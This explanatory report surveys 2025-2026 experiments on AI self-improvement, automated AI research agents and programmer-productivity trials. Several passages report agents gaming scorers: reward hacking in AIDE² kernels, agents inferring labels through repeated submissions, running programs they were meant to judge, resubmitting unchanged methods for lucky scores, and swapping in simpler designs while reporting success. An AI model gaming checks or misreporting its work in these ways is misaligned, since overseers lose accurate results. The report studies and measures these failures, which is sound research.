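People still do much of the preparation. Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems and reports that most took hours to set up. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematical problems were probably faster to set up because well-known ones often come with an agreed definition of a better answer.

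In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, applied the same method to the training of small language models. In his system, autoresearch, an agent edits the training program but can't change the file that prepares the data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Most of its changes are to settings. According to Garry's List, an earlier run kept 15 of 83 changes, including a smaller batch of text for each update, different learning rates and a narrower window of text for some layers.

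The agent found the 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, but they also worked on one with 24 layers. They cut the time to train the larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). This is good evidence that most of the gain was real, though both models are small and share a design. Autoresearch automates work that research engineers do all the time, but it doesn't change the agent itself, so the agent is no better at research on the next run.

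### Rewriting the agent's own harness

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent rewrite its own harness while the underlying model's weights stayed fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the researchers tested each change on programming problems instead.

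The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent read the logs of its test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

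The best score rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages. The evolved agents could view part of a file, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem, then use a model to choose the best one. Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation used for multiple attempts.

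The new harness also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems with the original harness and 59.5% with the new one. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a similar experiment on agents that do AI research. They work at Weco AI, which develops such an agent. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code on a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness and receives a grade for each new version, based on how well that version trains models, solves optimization puzzles and improves other agents' harnesses. The grade comes from data that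 the research agent never sees.

AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. It produced 99 rewrites, seven of which beat every earlier version, and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The first version always worked on its best solution so far, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies, from conservative to aggressive. The final version also read short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the later tests and left more of the budget for experiments.

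Seven successes are less impressive than they look, because the grades are noisy. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, the number that set a new record after the first would average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Two other full runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, no more than luck would produce. The timing of the records in the eight-day run is stronger evidence against luck. Lucky records come mostly at the beginning. Luck alone would produce only about 1.3 records from the 28th rewrite onwards, but the run had five.

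The best evidence comes from four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything it had been graded on. But an earlier version, from the 47th rewrite, did better than the final one on two of them, so some of the later rise in the grade didn't carry over to these benchmarks.

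### Reward hacking in the loop

A loop that keeps whatever scores well may also keep tricks that exploit flaws in the scoring, which would then pass to later versions. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this with kernels, which had not been among the graded tasks. The agents tried to speed up each kernel in isolation, and the researchers then used the kernels to train complete models and measured how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for Weco's human-designed agent.

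With only 38 test cases, these rates correspond to about 21, 12 and 15 cases. The fall during the run is probably real, but the three-case difference from the human-designed agent could easily be luck. A rate of one in three is still high, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites lowered the rate. Hiding the grade from the research agent may have helped, because tricks that work only on the visible score gain nothing.

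The outer loop also changed part of the scoring. In one task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring script and lost the results of all the other cases. The final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, although it may account for some of the rise in the score. A system that can edit its scoring script may also be able to make the scoring less strict, so a person should review any such change before the loop accepts it.

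### Editing the weights

Neither of these systems changes the model itself, which can severely limit the gains on some tasks. In *SIA* (2026), a kernel used in predicting protein structures became 1.14 times as fast when only the harness was changed, and 14 times as fast when the model's weights were trained as well.

In November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by letting a model edit its weights directly, with no training. The model has 27 billion weights and comes from the openly available Qwen3.5 family. It received its own graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace most of its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits.

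In one session, the model noted that about 80% of its answers had run out of tokens but that 96% of the completed ones were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction *u* along which they differed. It then changed two matrices in one layer by the rule

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW,

which removes 5% of what each matrix *W* contributes along that direction. On 490 problems it had not seen, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

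The best edit came from a later set of sessions and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. It increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then hit the token limit. The model probably improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model had eight sessions, each starting from the original weights. It withdrew its edit in five of them. The three edits it submitted gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The researchers write that the model only got better over the eight sessions, but three gains would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The model never tried to improve on an improved version of itself; the researchers leave that for future work.

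Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve problems. The 4-billion model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The researchers also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, then asked the undamaged model to repair it. The model found the right matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It also changed 19 matrices that didn't need repair. Without those extra changes, its repair would have restored accuracy to 55%.

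The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. It describes an earlier experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that often repeated itself endlessly. The edit raised the model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

### Why the gains level off

The two MIT results suggest one reason. Fixing an obvious fault can improve a model a great deal, but the fault can only be fixed once. Similarly, an edit that only helps the Qwen model finish its answers can't gain more than the share of answers it was losing to the token limit. Better tools help a programming agent use what its model can already do, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed model limits their system. Their best agent fell short of the best commercial ones.

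A fixed scorer also becomes less useful as the agent improves. An agent that solves half of 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a loop using that score can't reliably distinguish a one-point improvement from luck. The loop usually keeps large improvements, but once only small ones are left, many of the changes it keeps will be useless or harmful. In AIDE², when a version scores too high by luck, the outer agent edits it next, and a real improvement then has to beat that inflated score.

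Repeated testing can also cause a system to overfit, or learn the peculiarities of its test. If autoresearch had tried 700 useless changes and 2% of them had lowered the measured loss by luck, it would have kept 14. So its gain on the larger model matters more than the number of changes it kept.

Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes RRSI, a system designed to limit overfitting. RRSI restricts how much one rewrite can change and uses a critic to identify changes that seem aimed at a particular test. It scored up to 4.3 percentage points higher than an unrestricted version on unfamiliar benchmarks.

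### The cost of checking

A model can write a change in minutes, but testing it may take hours. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though each new agent was tested on only ten problems at first, and on more only if it did well. When researchers used AlphaEvolve on a problem in matrix multiplication, each candidate took about five hours on one chip, according to *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). The final answer also needed a check in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

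Huxiu cites a study, *RSI Tax*, in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. A model that proposed changes for free would therefore cut the total by only 6% to 25%. A better model could save more by needing fewer attempts, but each attempt would still have to be tested. Smaller improvements also require larger tests, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 100 times as many trials as detecting a ten-point gain.

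Some researchers try to avoid most of the testing. A system called ELITE makes several versions of an agent, compares their code and combines the features that seem compatible, without scoring each version on programming problems. Huxiu reports that ELITE reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in about a ninth of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 86.7%. But ELITE still has to check that its programs run, and only a conventional test could show that the final agent was better.

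### Does the improved system improve faster?

| System | What it changes | Who or what scores it | Gains on unseen tasks | Does the improved version make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program chosen by the user | Usually the user's own scorer | Depends on the program | No |
| Autoresearch | The training program of a small model | Loss on text kept out of training | Yes, on a larger model | No |
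| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Programming tests | Yes, but unevenly | Yes |
| AIDE² | A research agent's harness | A hidden grade | Yes, on four benchmarks | Only in a separate experiment |
| Qwen weight editing | The model's own weights | Its own tests and reserved problems | Yes, on maths | No |

AIDE² is less recursive than its paper's title suggests, because the agent being improved never took over the rewriting. Weco's human-designed agent made every change during the eight-day run, so the run shows that a fixed agent can improve a different one.

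The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agents it evolves make further changes to the code. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed quickly after the early rounds, whereas scores kept rising for longer when the evolved agents made them. This is evidence that a better programming agent can also be better at improving programming agents. However, the original agent was deliberately simple and so was easy to beat. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed throughout.

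Srikanth and colleagues ran a stricter test, which they call an ignition test. They had the evolved agent from the 47th rewrite run the outer loop and compared it with Weco's human-designed agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other, but three runs are too few to rule out luck. The researchers say a decisive comparison would be too expensive.

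The evidence therefore supports the claim that a weak agent can become better at improving itself for one round. For the gains to compound, several generations in a row would each have to be measurably better than the last at producing a successor, and none of these experiments shows that.

Two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), though those edits won't necessarily speed it up. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Huxiu reports that it reached 88.3% on SWE-bench Pro in a little over a third of the time its predecessor took to reach 86.7%. Choosing agents for their ability to produce better agents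 seems to work well, but human researchers devised that rule.

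## Agents given a whole research project

A self-modifying program starts with a fixed target and a way to score its results. A whole research project also requires turning a question into experiments, deciding which results to believe, and changing course when an idea fails. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Princeton gave agents such projects and got nearly opposite results.

### A weak model teaching a stronger one

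Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One open problem is how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. The student had to learn from the teacher's judgements, many of them wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

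(s − w) / (c − w),

where w is the teacher's score, c is the student's score after training on correct answers, and s is its score after training under the method being tested. A result of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. If the teacher scored 60% and a correctly trained student 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

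Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long. The agents could also invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The 23% is therefore a modest standard for human work, though the agents far exceeded it.

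Each agent worked in its own sandbox, ran its own experiments, and shared its code and findings with the others. One agent's method kept only half of the training examples, choosing those where the teacher's judgements best matched how the student already grouped similar examples. This recovered 75% of the gap.

Before the agents began, people chose the problem, assembled the data, wrote the scorer and supplied working versions of the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. The agents also got worse results when people prescribed the steps of the work.

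The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. They could submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, so some changed a single answer, checked whether the score rose, and inferred the correct label. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught. But with unlimited scoring, an agent can also try many versions without cheating and keep one that scored well by chance, so the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

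Results on other data are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 78% in the original experiment, so the best method may never have been tested on production systems. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method poorly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to improve the next large model.

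### Ten faults in small models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test with stronger protection against cheating. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

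For each fault, five agents read a survey of earlier work and then proposed one training method after another. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The scorer measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, its score would be

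(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4,

although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. The scorer also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking before each method ran. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each fault. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence of transfer than the April project's, though even the larger models were small.

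In the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the share of the distance closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The revised title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which is fairer because these failures already have several benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. It closed 67% of the distance for jailbreaks and 82% for deception, while the best human ideas closed 10% and 51%.

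The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could try about 150 methods for each fault and learn from every score. As in RE-Bench, being able to make many attempts was probably a large advantage. It was also hard to score well on a first attempt. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage, and a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, but it does show that many cheap, scored attempts can beat one considered proposal. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

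In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started from a direction the agents chose themselves. However, all the agents had read the same human-written literature, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods used a single approach that built on an earlier paper. The result suggests agents may not need a person to choose among known approaches, but it can't show that they could manage without human ideas.

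The most relevant experiment for self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the audit score, while Anthropic's training presumably had much wider aims. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment. Sonnet 5 did useful work on a stronger model, but people had decided what to fix and how to measure it.

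Cheating was less of a problem than in April. The monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of these became a reported result, though the monitor was itself a Claude model and may have missed some.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton wanted to test agents on questions that had no ready-made score and whose answers weren't online (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

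The first question was whether a language model's personality could be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to warn, without access to the correct answers, when changes in the incoming data had made a model less accurate.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments, and full web access. They could start sub-agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People patched a fault in the harness, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no hints about the research.

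The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors praised the agents' literature reviews and found their opening hypotheses similar to the approaches they had first tried themselves.

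They nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the one on data changes scored 1. The main complaint was poor evidence. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and when those tests failed, they switched to weaker ideas.

The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. The other agent gave up all six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offered no advantage for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors whose research question the agent had been given, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a few signals does not show that no signal would work.

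The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not start again, although each had more than half its model budget left at the end. They also forgot instructions over the six days, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents reported negative results and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A researcher can build on an honest negative result if the experiment was sound, but many of these experiments were too small to be conclusive.

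Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about data changes to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, to check whether the model or harness had caused the failures. The agent used real data that had changed over time, a clear improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Kirgis and colleagues found no new contribution in the result and saw most of the same failures. They don't report a grade from the original authors for this run, so it is weaker evidence than the first two, but it does make it less likely that the failures were specific to Claude or the first harness.

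Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. An agent that could answer three-quarters of such questions would still fail two in a row about 6% of the time. The cases were not a random sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclose this, along with the reviews and most of the agents' records. No person was given the same six days for comparison. The original authors had worked for months, so the result shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, as a person might after a week's work.

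The descriptions of how the agents failed are more informative than the two grades because they can be compared with other research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and sorted their failures into 45 patterns. It recommends checking an agent's working files as well as its final report, because a grader who sees only the report can miss serious faults in the work.

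### Ideas that look better on paper

The agents in the shadow evaluations started with reasonable ideas, but such ideas can still fail when someone tries them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how often this happens by having 43 experienced researchers carry out ideas about language models. Each got a random idea on a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether a person or the agent had written the idea.

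Experts had already rated the same ideas on paper, from 1 to 10:

| Rating | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than people's on every measure before they were carried out, and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores also fell further than those of people's ideas, and that is unlikely to be chance. The final difference between the two groups may be due to chance, because there were only 43 ideas and ideas vary a lot in quality. So the study shows that experts had overrated the AI's ideas on paper, but not that those ideas were worse than people's. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's next-step test, in which a judge rated suggestions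 from Claude that nobody had carried out.

Newer models may have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but an untested idea is just as hard to judge whichever model produced it. A company that uses agents to propose thousands of experiments will still have to choose which ones to run.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used agents running on models from 2025 to generate research ideas and test them. They took four of the ideas through to experiments. Three failed, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. People helped choose the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments and edited the paper.

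Their agents often replaced a difficult design with a simpler one when the code ran slowly, then reported success. One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though the standard method it was using for comparison performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison worthless. The agents at Princeton instead hedged their claims so heavily that one reviewer found it hard to tell what they had done. The newer agents may be more honest about their results, but agents in both studies kept building on experiments that a good researcher would have redesigned.

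Conference acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### What the score does for the agent

Chen and colleagues' main experiments and the two graded shadow evaluations all used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The harnesses and subjects differed, but the most important difference was probably how the agents' work was scored. An agent correcting sycophancy found out within about half an hour of training whether its latest idea had worked, so a bad choice wasted little. Reviewers told the agents at Princeton that their papers were weak, but the agents had no numerical measure of whether a dataset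 was good enough or which new experiment would rescue the project.

People supplied the question in both cases, but Anthropic's researchers also defined what a good answer would be, while the Princeton agents had to work that out for themselves. The agent that couldn't build an alarm argued instead that the approach offered no advantage, which was an easier task. Because the original authors liked the opening hypotheses, poor judgement about what would count as an answer seems a more likely cause of failure than a shortage of ideas.

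Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. Its own results support this where a trustworthy score exists. People's main task would then be to design scores that agents can't cheat, though Anthropic accepts that most alignment problems are much less tidy than the one it chose. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn about work that has no such score. Agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice, and adding more agents would not help if they all made the same mistake. A developer relying on that research could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

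Much of the work of making AI more capable can be scored, for example by a program's speed or a model's prediction error. Staff can also break an open question into parts that agents can test, which keeps people in the process but lets each of them try far more ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If very little does, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if they can't write a good NeurIPS paper. But the companies would need small experiments that predict results in a large model, and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that these can be hard to design.

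## Experiments and field data on programmers

The agents in these projects did most of the work alone. In most AI research, people still choose what to do and hand only part of it to an agent, so the gain depends on how much more those people get done with AI. This uplift is hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have produced without AI. A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure it, and in the best-known one, from early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower.

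### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, which paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already helped maintain. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

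Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. If so, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

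It was important to fix the list of tasks before randomly assigning them. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it writes wordier code or because people split their work into smaller tasks.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

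The raw averages differed by 34%, but by the programmers' own forecasts the jobs with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so the 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

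The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The lower end is close to zero, and a method that allowed for chance in the choice of programmers gave a somewhat wider interval, so the slowdown is not certain. The trial is much stronger evidence against the 20% cut in time that the programmers thought they had experienced, which is about five standard errors from the measured result on the logarithmic scale.

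Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. First, the programmers knew their projects very well and so needed less help, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of work they knew best. Second, the projects were large and complicated. Third, the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors rely on, such as why an odd line of code has to stay for the sake of older versions. Fourth, the AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Fifth, the programmers were over-optimistic about AI. They were free to work without it, and presumably would have done so more often if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

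The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown, because it comes from small subsets of the data. At first only one programmer appeared to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor. That person seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might make programmers faster with AI. A second programmer then corrected an earlier report and turned out to have more than 100 hours' experience. Adding that person's tasks reduced the apparent speed-up to roughly zero.

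The trial tested early-2025 tools on mature projects. The time horizons of the best models grew more than tenfold over the following year. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up the same programmers.

### Why the second trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) published the estimates in February along with an explanation of why it didn't trust them:

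| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so even at face value they don't establish a speed-up. METR worried most about which programmers took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

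Another programmer said they avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. If this person submitted only a four-hour job that AI shortened by 10%, and left out one of the 20-hour jobs, the trial would record a saving of 10%, even though AI would cut the total time for both jobs from 24 hours to 5.6, or by 77%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up. Most programmers did not report holding jobs back, which somewhat limits the bias, but the missing people and jobs are those AI was likely to help most.

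Timing the work had also become harder, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR believes, mostly from talking to participants, that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the second trial, objects to presenting the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost and doubts that anyone can still run a good controlled experiment when nearly every programmer uses AI. METR is more hopeful, and its proposals include shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing work that suits the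 tool, but would also make the work less realistic.

### Faster work and more valuable work

The 20-hour job also shows why time saved can be misleading. If nobody would have spent 20 hours on it, AI made the job worth doing rather than saving 18 hours, and the gain is the value of the result minus the two hours it took.

A researcher who works 40 hours a week might use AI to finish her usual work in 30 hours and spend the other ten building charts and dashboards that would have taken her 50 hours by hand. In 40 hours, she would do work that would have taken 90 hours without AI, which is 2.25 times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are only as useful to her project as five more hours of her usual work, the value of her week would rise by an eighth.

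METR (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with the agent as they would have without it, on the tasks where they used it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to the agent.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students, about their work in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, across three questions, including one on how many copies of the respondent without AI a team would have to hire to replace them. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to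 rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

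In that trial, programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by about half. If the survey's respondents made proportionally the same error, their range of 1.4 to 2 would shrink to roughly 0.9 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether the error carries over from 16 programmers with older tools, or from judgements of speed to judgements of value, but a survey answer of 1.4 could still reflect no gain at all. AI companies' polls of their own staff have the same weakness.

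### A company that doubled its pull requests

Records of what people did don't depend on their memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project, and colleagues usually review it before merging it.

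The records cover 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the announcement, each active programmer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that rise, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. It is less certain that AI caused this later gain, since productive programmers may use AI more. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate could be due to chance.

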